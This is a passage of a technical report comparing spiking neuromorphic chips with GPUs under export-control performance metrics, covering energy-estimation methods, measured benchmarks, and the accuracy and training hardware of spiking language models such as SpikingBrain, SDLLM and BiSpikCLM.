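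Some spiking chips could reach the 8 TOPS threshold in 3A991.p, which also counts simple additions. SpiNNaker2 performs about 5.9 trillion operations per second, including its Arm processors, and would pass the threshold if its clock ran at about 405 megahertz instead of 300. Tianjic performs about 1.5 trillion. Loihi 2 performs about 0.9 trillion if each synapse counts as two operations and each neuron operation as one, but its dense-equivalent rate is 17.4 trillion.

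### Scores compared

SpiNNaker2 has a higher TPP than Tianjic and Loihi 2 unless officials accept Intel's dense-equivalent figure. But it is the slowest of the three at processing spikes, with a published rate of 1.8 billion synaptic operations per second, compared with 330 billion for Loihi 2 and 608 billion for Tianjic.

The last two columns of the table show how many times higher the score would have to be to reach each threshold. Chips with planar transistors have no countable area, so the densities in brackets show what the result would be if the whole die counted.

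| Chip | Reading | TPP | Performance density | Increase needed for 1,600 | Increase needed for 4,800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loihi 2 | Oh and Lee's rate, 8 bits | 2.7 | 0.09 | 594 times | 1,780 times |
| Loihi 2 | Intel's synaptic rate, 8 bits | 5.3 | 0.17 | 303 times | 909 times |
| Loihi 2 | Intel's synaptic rate, 24 bits | 15.8 | 0.51 | 101 times | 303 times |
| Loihi 2 | Intel's synaptic rate, 32 bits | 21.1 | 0.68 | 76 times | 227 times |
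| Loihi 2 | 32 bits, with neuron programs | 31.1 | 1.0 | 51 times | 154 times |
| Loihi 2 | Dense-equivalent rate, 8 bits | 139 | 4.5 | 12 times | 35 times |
| SpiNNaker2 | Spike processing only | 0.03 | (0.0003) | 56,000 times | 167,000 times |
| SpiNNaker2 | MAC arrays | 46.7 | (0.46) | 34 times | 103 times |
| SpiNNaker2 | MAC arrays and Arm processors | 49.6 | (0.49) | 32 times | 97 times |
| Tianjic | Reported spiking rate | 9.7 | (0.67) | 164 times | 493 times |
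| Tianjic | Peak from the circuit design | 12.0 | (0.83) | 134 times | 401 times |
| Darwin3 | Estimate from power | about 22 | – | about 74 times | about 220 times |

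## Do spiking chips save as much energy as operation counts suggest?

Engineers build spiking chips mainly to save energy. Most papers on spiking networks estimate the saving by counting operations, as the US score does. Researchers multiply the number of MACs by 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the number of additions by 0.9. Both figures come from a 2014 survey by the engineer Mark Horowitz and apply to a 45-nanometre process. *Brain-Inspired Online Adaptation for Remote Sensing with Spiking Neural Network* (2024) gives the MAC figure as the sum of 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and 0.9 for an addition.

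*Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes a spiking network that reconstructs images from the signals of retinal cells, using about 5 billion synaptic operations per sample. A dense network of the same shape would need about 68 billion MACs.

Dense network: 68 billion × 4.6 picojoules = 313 millijoules

Spiking network: 5 billion × 0.9 picojoules = 4.5 millijoules

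The estimated energy saving is about 70-fold. Skipping silent inputs cuts the number of operations by a factor of 13.6, and replacing multiply-accumulate operations with additions cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 5.1.

The factor of 5.1 assumes that both networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which few engineers would choose for a low-power device. *Brain-Inspired Online Adaptation* instead assumes 0.1 picojoules for each 32-bit integer addition in its spiking network, but still 4.6 picojoules for each floating-point MAC in the ordinary network. This gives the spiking network a 46-fold advantage per operation, before counting any savings from skipped inputs. Much of that advantage comes from switching to integers, which an ordinary network could also use if it were quantised.

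Many spiking networks also perform some ordinary multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). *SCINTILLA-SNN* (2026), a network that predicts whether a tumour has grown along nerves, performs 17.5 billion additions and 4.4 billion operations that its energy model counts as MACs. The MACs are a fifth of the operations but use more than half of the estimated 36 millijoules. The dense version would use 834 millijoules.

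Researchers who use the method often acknowledge its limits. *SpikeAD* (2026) states that its estimate excludes memory access, data movement, routing and control. *NAVIR* (2026) notes that Horowitz published energy figures for single operations, not a method for whole models. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) defends the estimates as a way to compare algorithms qualitatively. The estimates are reasonable for comparing two versions of the same spiking network, but they are a weak basis for predicting how much energy a chip will use.

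### What the estimate omits

The largest omission is usually the energy needed to read weights. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022) uses 10 picojoules for a read from an 8-kilobyte memory in the same 45-nanometre process, 20 for 32 kilobytes and 100 for a megabyte. A read from the 32-kilobyte memory takes 22 times as much energy as the addition that follows it. *Neuromorphic Parameter Estimation for Power Converter Health Monitoring Using Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) cites a measured 9.9 picojoules per synaptic operation on a 40-nanometre neuromorphic chip, eleven times the usual figure of 0.9.

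Oh and Lee built their simulator, SpikeBill, to include these costs. In simplified form, its equation for the energy of one time step is

energy = synaptic events × energy per event + neurons × energy per update + messages × energy per message + static power × length of the step

A chip draws static power whether or not it is doing useful work. The step lasts as long as the slowest core or the busiest link takes, plus the time all the cores take to synchronise. The full equation has separate terms for generating spikes and for each hop a message makes between routers or chips.

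SpikeBill's values for Loihi 2 can be applied to the earlier example layer, which has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons, four time steps and a firing rate of 10%. With 8-bit weights, the layer fills eight cores, so each of its 400 input spikes becomes eight messages. A core needs about 11 microseconds per step to process its share, and synchronisation adds another 1.8 microseconds.

| Cost | Amount | Energy (microjoules) |
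| --- | --- | --- |
| Synaptic events, including weight reads | 400,000 at 23.1 picojoules | 9.2 |
| Neuron updates | 4,000 at up to 47.3 picojoules | 0.2 |
| Messages | 3,200 at 72.2 picojoules | 0.2 |
| Static power | 0.23 watts for 52 microseconds | 11.9 |
| Total | | 21.5 |

The usual estimate for this layer is 400,000 × 0.9 picojoules, or 0.36 microjoules, about one sixtieth of the total. Static energy is the largest part of the total because it is counted for the whole chip, although the layer uses only 8 of the 128 cores. If other layers kept the remaining cores busy, this layer's share of the static energy would fall to 0.7 microjoules and its total to about 10 microjoules.

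The usual estimate for the ordinary layer is 4.6 microjoules, for a million MACs at 4.6 picojoules each. That estimate also leaves out weight reads and static power, so none of this shows that an ordinary chip would use less energy.

### Three published transformers

Oh and Lee surveyed the methods for determining energy use in 17 papers on spiking transformers and spiking language models from 2023 to 2026. Ten used the 45-nanometre estimate exactly and three used a close variant. One of the other four added a term for memory access. None of the 17 reported energy measured on neuromorphic hardware.

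They then recalculated the energy of three spiking image-recognition transformers from this literature for a system of Loihi 2 chips, using the published firing rates. Two are versions of the Spike-driven Transformer (SDT), and the third is Spikingformer. All three run for four time steps.

| Millijoules per image | SDT V1 | Spikingformer | SDT V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published estimate | 4.5 | 7.5 | 32.8 |
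| Events as a chip would count them, at 0.9 picojoules | 8.5 | 7.4 | 24.2 |
| Same events at the chip's energy per event | 185 | 158 | 588 |
| With neuron updates and messages | 249 | 221 | 721 |
| With static power | 353 | 317 | 970 |
| Final figure divided by published estimate | 78 | 42 | 30 |

Correcting the energy per event multiplies the estimate by more than 20, far more than any other correction. After the corrections, SDT V1 would use more energy on the chips than Spikingformer, although its published estimate is lower.

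Static power matters because the models need 164 to 189 chips, although 17 to 24 would be enough to hold their neurons and weights. The extra chips hold copies of the weights, because a convolution applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, and every core that handles part of the image needs that set in its own memory. A larger version of SDT V2 would need 506 chips, and static power would account for half its energy use.

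Oh and Lee also calculated a lower bound, assuming that the system stores each weight only once and that every uncertain chip parameter takes its most favourable value. No real system could achieve this bound, but even then the three models would use 26, 14 and 10 times as much energy as their published estimates. The original papers did not claim to predict chip energy, and Oh and Lee did not test those papers' comparisons with ordinary networks.

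### How reliable is SpikeBill?

Oh and Lee took no measurements on physical chips. SpikeBill's energy figures agree within 0.25% with those of an older simulator of the first Loihi, but both programs used the same chip parameters and spikes, so the agreement mainly shows that they count events the same way. The older simulator was off by 2.7 to 11.7% when its developers compared it with real Loihi boards.

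The Loihi 2 results are less certain. Intel has not published the chip's energy per event, so Oh and Lee multiplied the first Loihi's values by 0.65, a factor they fitted to measurements of one driving network. A second network gave a similar factor. For a third, Intel's audio denoiser, SpikeBill predicted 0.16 to 0.31 milliwatts of dynamic power (the power that computation adds to the static level). The published figure was 3.48 milliwatts, 11 to 22 times as high. SpikeBill leaves out the energy used by input, output and the processors that manage the chip, which may explain part of the gap. Similar overheads may explain why a language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips used 6.9 times as much energy per token as its developers' single-chip estimate.

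Intel's test of Hala Point, by contrast, suggests that SpikeBill's nominal value may be too high for a network that fits the chips well. The efficiency and sparsity that Intel reported imply about 13 picojoules per synaptic operation, including all other energy use, while SpikeBill assigns 23 picojoules to the synaptic event alone. Oh and Lee still get 52, 28 and 19 times the published estimates when they use the lowest factor in their range, which puts a synaptic event at 11.7 picojoules. The exact multiples are uncertain, but the usual estimate is probably at least ten times too low for models like these.

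### Quantised networks as the comparison

A spiking network may use much more energy than its published estimate and still use less than an ordinary network. *STEP* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a 30-million-parameter transformer, using an energy model that includes some memory traffic.

| Version | Arithmetic (millijoules) | Memory (millijoules) | Total (millijoules) |
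| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Quantised | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking version uses much less energy than the floating-point one but slightly more than the quantised one. The quantised version processes its activations one bit at a time and skips the zero bits, much as a spiking chip skips silent inputs. Its short activations also need little memory traffic, while the spiking version must store 32-bit potentials at every time step.

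The two versions use nearly the same amount of energy in this result, and which one uses less depends on the assumed memory. The model assumes 3.12 picojoules per bit, the energy needed to access a 16-megabyte cache, but spiking chips keep their potentials in much smaller blocks of memory. If memory access took 12% less energy, the two versions would be equal. If it took half as much, the spiking version would use 14.4 millijoules and the other version 16.4. The model also leaves out weight reads, which use the most energy in SpikeBill.

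Yan and colleagues derived a more general condition in their paper on the energy efficiency of spiking networks. They compared each rate-coded spiking network with its equivalent quantised network. For arithmetic alone in a large layer, the spiking network saves energy if

time steps × firing rate < k × (1 − activation sparsity)

where k is the energy of a MAC divided by that of an addition. If 80% of the quantised network's activations are zero, k is 2 and the spiking network runs for five steps, its firing rate must be below 8%.

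Moving data makes the condition stricter. In the 2026 version of the paper, sending a spike as a separate packet costs 3 picojoules per hop, while streaming dense data costs 0.25 per bit. Against a quantised network with 80% zeros, the spiking network then breaks even at a firing rate of about 30% for one time step, 8.2% for three and 5.7% for five. (The last figure assumes 4-bit weights and the others 8-bit.)

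The spiking network breaks even at a firing rate of 5.7%, but representing 20% non-zero activations over five steps takes a rate of at least 4%. To stay within the limit, those activations can average no more than 1.4 spikes each. The limit also depends on the hardware. Changing the researchers' energy figures by 50%, one at a time, moved it to as low as 3.4% and as high as 10.8%, with data movement having the largest effect.

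Yan and colleagues also measured the activity of trained networks and put it into their model. An image-recognition network running for three steps used 1.3% less energy than its quantised counterpart, but at seven steps it used 2.2 times as much. A spiking version of Llama 2 7B running for 15 steps used 3.8 times as much as its quantised version. Its neurons fire so often that streaming all the outputs takes less energy than sending separate packets, and it has to stream 15 one-bit values for every 4-bit value the quantised version streams.

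Better hardware or coding could change the outcome. If sending data in packets took no more energy per bit than streaming it, the spiking version of the image network would use less energy than the non-spiking version in all 12 configurations tested, instead of one. With time-to-first-spike coding, it would use less in seven, and 34% less in the best case.

### Where spiking chips win

Measurements on real chips show large savings for some tasks. In *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2*, Meszaros, Knight and colleagues (2025) ran spiking networks that recognise spoken digits from audio an artificial cochlea had already turned into spikes. Loihi 2 used 0.33 to 0.46 millijoules per recording and took about 1.5 milliseconds. An Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with an embedded GPU, used 85 to 94 millijoules and took 26 to 28 milliseconds.

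Processing 128 recordings at once cut the Jetson's energy to between 6.5 and 8.3 millijoules per recording, about 20 times Loihi 2's instead of 250 times, but each batch took more than 150 milliseconds. Meszaros and colleagues expect 8-bit weights, which Loihi 2 used but their GPU software did not support, to improve the batched result by about another factor of four. Batching worked poorly for networks whose connections delay spikes by different amounts. For these, the GPU was most efficient with only four recordings at a time, and Loihi 2 kept an advantage of more than 100-fold.

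The comparison still favours Loihi 2 in two ways. The researchers loaded the input into the chip's memory beforehand, so the measurement excludes the energy needed to feed in live data. They also had the Jetson simulate the spiking network, although an ordinary network designed for a GPU might use less energy to recognise the digits.

In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*, Pierro, Abreu and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that remove noise from speech as it arrives. On Loihi 2 they ran a recurrent network, which carries a compact state from one moment to the next, after removing most of its weights and making many of its activations zero. On a Jetson's GPU they ran an ordinary dense network. The network on Loihi 2 had 42 times lower latency and used 149 times less energy.

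The gap is smaller when each chip has to wait for new sound, which arrives in a frame every 8 milliseconds. Loihi 2 then used 1,128 microjoules per frame, and the Jetson used 36,528, or 32 times as much. Loihi 2 averaged 141 milliwatts, close to the lowest static power that Oh and Lee found for the chip, so it probably used most of this energy while waiting.

Processing ten frames together reduced the Jetson's energy to 3,720 microjoules per frame, only 3.3 times Loihi 2's. But collecting ten frames takes 80 milliseconds, and the standard that Pierro and colleagues cite allows a total delay of 40 milliseconds. The Jetson used 32-bit floating point, so quantising its model would probably have narrowed the energy gap further.

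*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compares Loihi 2 with a GPU on the task of describing images with as few active features as possible. The GPU was often much faster, but Loihi 2 used substantially less dynamic energy. That comparison leaves out static power, which accounts for 58 to 88% of total power in the Loihi 2 measurements that Oh and Lee cite.

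An energy result can depend as much on what the researcher counts as on the chip. Oh and Lee found two reports of the same keyword-recognition measurement on the first Loihi, one giving 270 microjoules per inference and the other 37. The lower figure leaves out the small processors that manage the chip. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) counted only the Loihi 2 chip on one side of its comparison but had to count a Jetson's whole system-on-chip on the other.

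The tasks with the clearest energy savings share several features. The network fits on one chip, so its weights never move between chips. Data arrive continuously and the user needs an answer at once, so a GPU cannot spread its overhead over a large batch. Most inputs or activations are zero, and the network keeps its state instead of reprocessing earlier data. A data centre that serves a large language model to thousands of users has few of these features.

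### What a low operation count can hide

An H100 rated at 700 watts performs up to 990 trillion 8-bit MACs per second, or about 0.7 picojoules per MAC when all of its rated power is counted. A synaptic operation on Loihi 2 uses roughly 13 picojoules by Intel's Hala Point test and 23 or more by SpikeBill's estimate. To use less energy than a fully busy H100, a spiking network would therefore have to replace every 19 to 33 dense MACs with one synaptic operation. Intel's test network replaced 100 dense MACs with each synaptic operation, but it processed random noise. A spiking network could much more easily use less energy than a GPU generating text for one user, because that GPU uses far more energy per useful MAC.

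TPP does not account for any of this energy use. The roughly 3,000 Loihi 2 chips that match one H100's TPP would draw about 690 watts in static power alone, almost the H100's entire power rating. Although their total TPP would stay the same, those chips could do many times the H100's useful work on a very sparse network but use 20 or 30 times the energy to do about the same work on a dense one.

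## How capable are spiking language models, and what hardware trained them?

Researchers made the most capable spiking language models by taking an ordinary open model that was already trained, changing parts of it and rewriting its activations as spikes. The converted models usually score somewhat below the originals. Most also need at least as many operations as the originals, so they don't provide the very sparse workload that a spiking chip would need to compete with a GPU.

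### Four projects and the models they started from

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 7 and 76 billion parameters, converted from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The larger is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 17 feed-forward networks, all initially copied from the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Each token passes through only two of them, so about 12 billion parameters are active for each token.

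The same group released a successor in 2026, converting the newer Qwen3-4B into a model with 5 billion parameters (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, *SpikingBrain2.0*). *Spike-driven Large Language Model* presents SDLLM, a conversion method that its developers applied to Llama 2, Llama 3 and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In *BiSpikCLM*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained a spiking model with 1.3 billion parameters from random starting weights, using Meta's OPT-1.3B as a teacher.

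The SpikingBrain models lost accuracy when the researchers replaced the attention mechanism and again when they introduced spikes. The table gives both losses in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Ordinary model | Test | Lost through the new architecture | Lost through spikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 8.4 | 2.1 |
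| SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| SDLLM, 8 time steps | Qwen2.5-14B | Average of six question-answering tests | none | 4.8 |
| SDLLM, 16 time steps | Qwen2.5-14B | Same six tests | none | 1.1 |
| SDLLM, 32 time steps | Qwen2.5-14B | Same six tests | none | 0.2 |

Spikes can therefore represent a large model quite accurately, as their equivalence with quantised networks suggests. The 32-step version of SDLLM also uses 6-bit weights instead of 4-bit, so the extra steps do not account for all of its improvement. SpikingBrain-76B scored slightly below Qwen2.5-7B despite having about ten times as many parameters.

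BiSpikCLM averaged 42.2% on eight question-answering tests, against 49.7% for its teacher, OPT-1.3B. Random guessing would score about 34%, because the questions offer only about two to four answers each, so BiSpikCLM kept about half of its teacher's advantage over guessing. Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe its score as competitive. BiSpikCLM was trained on 10 billion tokens of text and OPT on 180 billion, so some of the gap may come from the smaller dataset.

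Spiking models lose more accuracy on multi-step reasoning tasks. Llama 3 8B solved 48.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Its SDLLM versions solved 18.8% with 8 time steps, 31.8% with 16, and 46.6% with 32 time steps and 6-bit weights.

SpikingBrain2.0 also did much worse than its ordinary counterpart on hard mathematics. Its best version scored 43.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, against 73.3% for the version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length. Spikes didn't cause this loss, because the AIME score came from the version without them. The researchers report the spiking version's accuracy on eight general tests such as MMLU.

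These models are small by current standards. SpikingBrain-76B scored 70.8% on MMLU with spikes, about the same as the 70% that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. MMLU and AIME are now too easy for the leading models, and developers test those models on long software projects and research mathematics. None of the four spiking projects reports results on such work.

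### Where the long-context speed comes from

SpikingBrain's most striking result is its speed on very long texts. Given a prompt of a million tokens on 32 H100 GPUs, SpikingBrain-7B produced its first token in 1.05 seconds, compared with 27.9 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B. The developers also report a speed-up of more than 100 times at four million tokens, but they extrapolated Qwen's time at that length.

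The speed comes from the attention design. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the attention work. Half of SpikingBrain-7B's layers compare each token with only the last 4,096 tokens. The other half use linear attention, which compresses all the text so far into a table of fixed size. In both kinds of layer, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

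Pan and colleagues separated the effects of the new attention, the experts and the spikes in a 2025 experiment on Qwen3-1.7B. They added the three in every combination and measured the time to the first token for a 128,000-token prompt.

| Version | Time to first token (seconds) | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 12.6 | 61.8 |
| New attention | 4.7 | 56.1 |
| Spikes | 12.6 | 61.2 |
| New attention and spikes | 4.7 | 54.9 |
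| New attention, experts and spikes | 5.1 | 55.0 |

Adding spikes did not change the time, because a GPU runs the spiking version as ordinary integer arithmetic. The new attention cut the time by nearly eight seconds but lowered the MMLU score by more than five points. In a recall test that hid one item in a text of about 8,000 tokens, the original model found the item 98% of the time and the version with the new attention found it 44% of the time. A longer conversion might narrow that gap, since this one used only 5 billion tokens.

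SpikingBrain2.0 uses a different mixture of attention types. Nine of its 36 layers attend only to the most relevant blocks of earlier text, 26 use an improved form of linear attention, and the last keeps full attention. This mixture let it produce its first token about ten times as fast as Qwen3-4B with a prompt of four million tokens. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens on eight A100s, however, it took 9.0 milliseconds to generate each new token, compared with 6.3 for Qwen3-4B. It became faster at generating tokens only at about half a million tokens.

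More efficient attention matters for a rule based on arithmetic rates because it reduces the number of MACs needed to process a long text. But the reduction applies equally on GPUs, and many ordinary models use similar designs.

### Does the number of operations fall?

Pan and colleagues report that the spikes in SpikingBrain-7B reach 69% sparsity. To convert a layer's activations into spikes, the model first computes a threshold, which in the standard setting is the average size of the activations divided by 3. If the average size is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2. The model then divides each activation by the threshold, rounds the result to a whole number and sends it in binary-weighted code, one digit per time step.

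| Activation | Whole number | Binary digits | Spikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 5 | 101 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 011 | 2 |
| −0.4 | −2 | 010, with a negative spike | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 000 | 0 |

In this example, 7 of the 12 digits are zero, so the sparsity is 58%. Yet the four activations produce five spikes, while an ordinary chip would use four MACs per receiving neuron, or three if it skipped the zero activation.

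The same thing happens in the real model. With three time steps and 31% of the digits active, the formula gives 0.93 additions per dense MAC. A direct count gives 1.13 spikes per activation, presumably because about 6% of the values are larger than 7 and need more than three digits. An ordinary chip that skipped the 18.4% of activations that send no spikes would need 0.82 MACs per dense MAC, so the spiking version performs about 38% more operations than that chip would.

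The developers estimate a 43-fold energy saving over 16-bit arithmetic, but the saving comes from using less energy per operation rather than from performing fewer operations. In an appendix, they note that memory delivers weights in blocks, so a chip could still fetch weights for inputs that don't spike.

Applying the formula to the other models gives a similar picture.

| Model | Time steps | Firing rate | Additions per dense MAC |
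| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | 7 | 35.7% | 2.5 |
| SDLLM, Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 21.2% | 1.7 |
| SDLLM, Qwen2.5-14B | 16 | 21.3% | 3.4 |
| SDLLM, Qwen2.5-14B, 6-bit weights | 32 | 21.5% | 6.9 |
| BiSpikCLM-1.3B | 2 | 19.2% | 0.38 |
| BiSpikCLM-1.3B | 4 | 18.4% | 0.74 |

SpikingBrain2.0 loses less accuracy from spiking than its predecessor but performs more than twice as many additions. SDLLM shows the same trade-off within a single model. Its most accurate version comes within 0.2 points of the original but needs almost seven additions to replace each MAC.

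*Spike-driven Large Language Model* nevertheless reports a fall in operations from 13.5 trillion to 1.4 trillion for the eight-step version. Its figures match a count that scales each operation by the bit widths of its inputs, so adding a 4-bit weight counts for much less than a 16-bit MAC. By that measure, the eight-step model needs 15% less computation than an ordinary 4-bit model, while the sixteen-step model needs 70% more. TPP scales operations by the bit width of the wider input only, so it would not reduce the count by the same amount.

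The SDLLM team also tried to make the network sparser by setting more activations to zero. In one group of layers in Llama 2 7B, this cut the firing rate from 22% to 10%, or 0.8 additions per dense MAC. The average score on six tests fell from 66.4 to 60.4, ten points below the original model's.

BiSpikCLM is the exception because its neurons send fewer spikes than there are inputs. Guo and colleagues calculate that its two-step version needs 5% of OPT's operations, but its average firing rate implies 38% in the layers that use spikes. They use the same formula as this report, so the difference is hard to explain unless the layers with the most operations fire much less than average. At either figure, BiSpikCLM has the clearest saving of the four models, but it is also the least capable.

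If regulators counted each addition as a MAC, most of these models would need a higher TPP on a spiking chip than on an ordinary one with the same weight precision.

### A simulated chip for SpikingBrain2.0

The second SpikingBrain project included a design for an array of adders that could process its spikes. The researchers laid out the circuit in software for a 28-nanometre process and simulated its power use with real network inputs, but did not manufacture it. Compared with a design that multiplies 8-bit numbers, the spiking array took up 71% less area and drew 47% less power at 500 megahertz.

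These figures don't measure the energy each circuit needs to finish the same job. The spiking array receives the spikes for each activation over seven successive time steps. If the ordinary design has the same number of units and handles a complete 8-bit number in each clock cycle, it finishes a matrix seven times as fast. The spiking array would then use about 3.7 times as much energy per matrix, because it draws 53% of the power for seven times as long. It would use less energy only if it could skip most of the empty steps or the ordinary design were much slower than assumed here.

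TPP can also overstate how much work a chip does, as this array shows. Its 128 × 128 adders can perform 8.2 trillion additions per second at 500 megahertz. Counting each addition as an 8-bit MAC gives a TPP of 131. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary array with that TPP would do seven times as much work.

### Training by conversion

Conversion takes relatively little training because the new model keeps most of what the original learned. The SpikingBrain researchers copied nearly all of the original model's weights, including those in the attention layers, then trained the altered model on more text to adjust the weights to the new attention. This took about 150 billion tokens for SpikingBrain-7B, compared with the 18 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5.

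Its successor needed only 14 billion, partly because of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next word, which provides much more information than the single word that actually came next. Pan and colleagues also trained the attention layers of the 2026 model to match those of Qwen3-4B. The altered model initially predicted text little better than chance, but after 3 billion tokens it had recovered 96% of Qwen3's MMLU score. Long texts needed separate training, even though the original model could handle them.

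Spikes play almost no part in this process. For SpikingBrain-7B, the researchers could add them at the end, using 128 text samples to set the scale of the numbers. This took about an hour and a half on one GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. Spikes can also be present during training, but the GPU works with whole numbers and never unfolds them into time steps. To trace errors back, it treats the rounding step as if it left the number unchanged, a method called straight-through estimation.

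The basic version of SDLLM requires no training, though the sparser version described above needs some further training. Language models often have a few activations that are much larger than the rest, which makes rounding the others inaccurate. SDLLM multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix that spreads these large values across many neurons, then rounds the results and turns them into positive and negative spikes.

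### Training through the spikes themselves

Conversion works best when the spiking neuron is equivalent to a quantised one. BiSpikCLM's neurons leak and carry their potentials from step to step, so Guo and colleagues had to train it as a spiking network.

This is difficult because training depends on knowing how a small change in each weight would alter the error. If a neuron's threshold is 1 and its potential rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the output stays at zero. The derivative of the output is therefore zero, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. At the threshold, the output jumps from zero to one and the derivative is undefined.

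A surrogate gradient solves this by replacing the derivative with that of a smooth curve. The neuron still produces ordinary spikes when the network runs, and the curve is used only to trace errors back. Guo and colleagues use

surrogate = (α / 2) ÷ (1 + (π × α × x / 2)²)

where x is the potential minus the threshold and α sets the width of the curve. With their value of α = 2, the surrogate is 1 at the threshold, 0.39 at a distance of 0.4 and 0.09 at a distance of 1.

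A weight also affects later time steps, because part of the potential carries over. The training method, backpropagation through time, therefore keeps a trace for each input, which grows by 1 when the input spikes and is multiplied by the leak factor β at every step. The weight's gradient is the sum, over all time steps, of the error signal times the surrogate times the trace.

For example, the neuron described earlier had a threshold of 1 and a β of 0.5. Input A spiked at every step, B at the second and C at the third.

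| Time step | Potential | Surrogate | Trace of A | Trace of B | Trace of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose an extra spike at any step would reduce the error by the same amount. Ignoring the reset, the totals are 2.56 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.91 for C, so training would increase A's weight the most.

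The neuron did not fire at the first step, but that step still contributed to the result. Training therefore loses much of the sparsity that makes spiking networks attractive. A silent neuron sends nothing forward, but it still has a surrogate and an error signal, both ordinary multi-bit numbers. To pass the error back to the previous layer, the computer has to multiply that signal by all the neuron's incoming weights. Of the three matrix multiplications in each training step, this one is dense at any firing rate. The other two involve spikes and could skip zeros, but GPUs normally run them as dense multiplications too.

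Memory use also grows with the number of time steps, because the computer has to keep the potentials and spikes from every step until it has traced the errors back. Four steps need roughly four times as much activation storage and arithmetic as one step. Guo and colleagues found little benefit beyond four steps in a smaller version of their model.

They used distillation to make up for the limited training data, training the student on its teacher's word probabilities, attention patterns and intermediate activations. Together, these additions raised the smaller version's average accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and the word probabilities helped most.

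Very few teams have trained large language models this way. SpikeGPT, an earlier model with 216 million parameters, averaged 34.3%, about the level of guessing, on the eight tests used for BiSpikCLM. The time-coded version of GPT-2 XL by Zhao, Omidi and colleagues has 1.5 billion parameters, slightly more than BiSpikCLM. All the larger models discussed here are conversions.

### Learning on spiking chips

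Spiking chips can also learn without a GPU. Many support local learning rules, in which a connection changes its weight using only information available at that connection. In the best-known rule, the weight increases if the input neuron fires just before the receiving neuron and decreases if it fires just after. Loihi 2 can combine this timing with another signal, such as a reward or an error.

Local rules avoid the dense backward pass, but they give a neuron deep in the network no information about how its output affected the final error. Researchers have mostly used them for small classifiers, or for a final layer that learns new categories using features from a GPU-trained network.

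Event-based gradients are more promising for deep networks. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* implements a method called EventProp on that chip. EventProp calculates how the error depends on the exact times of the spikes. It avoids dense error signals because, in the backward pass, neurons exchange these signals only at the times they fired in the forward pass. The messages are therefore as sparse as the original spikes.

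But this was a tiny demonstration, in which the network learned to sort points on a flat drawing of the yin-yang symbol into three classes. Neurons that start out silent are also hard to activate with this kind of training, because a neuron that never fires sends no error signal.

Memory is another obstacle to training a language model on these chips. Training with a common optimiser such as Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 112 gigabytes, not counting activations, which would fill the memory of about 4,700 Loihi 2 chips. Even the spoken-digit networks that Meszaros and colleagues ran on Loihi 2 were trained on a GPU.

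### The chips behind the models

All the large spiking models therefore depend on chips that TPP measures well. The table estimates the operations used to create each model, assuming six per active parameter per token. The BiSpikCLM figure is also multiplied by four to account for its four time steps. The SpikingBrain2.0 figure is an upper limit based on the GPUs' peak speed.

| Model | Hardware | Additional training operations |
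| --- | --- | --- |
| SpikingBrain-7B | Hundreds of MetaX C550 GPUs | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| SpikingBrain-76B | Hundreds of MetaX C550 GPUs | 1.2 × 10²² |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | A100 GPUs for 4,656 GPU-hours | at most 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| BiSpikCLM-1.3B | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

A version of SpikingBrain2.0 that also processes images took another 1,977 GPU-hours, for a total of about 6,600.

The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and the RTX 4090 about 5,300, so both exceed the main threshold of 4,800. The TPP of the C550, a chip from the Chinese company MetaX, can be estimated from the training run. Pan and colleagues measured 1,558 tokens per second on each C550 and calculated that this was 23.4% of what the chip's peak speed would allow. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that implies a peak of about 280 trillion operations per second. If these were 16-bit operations, the C550's TPP would be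 about 4,500, slightly less than the A100's.

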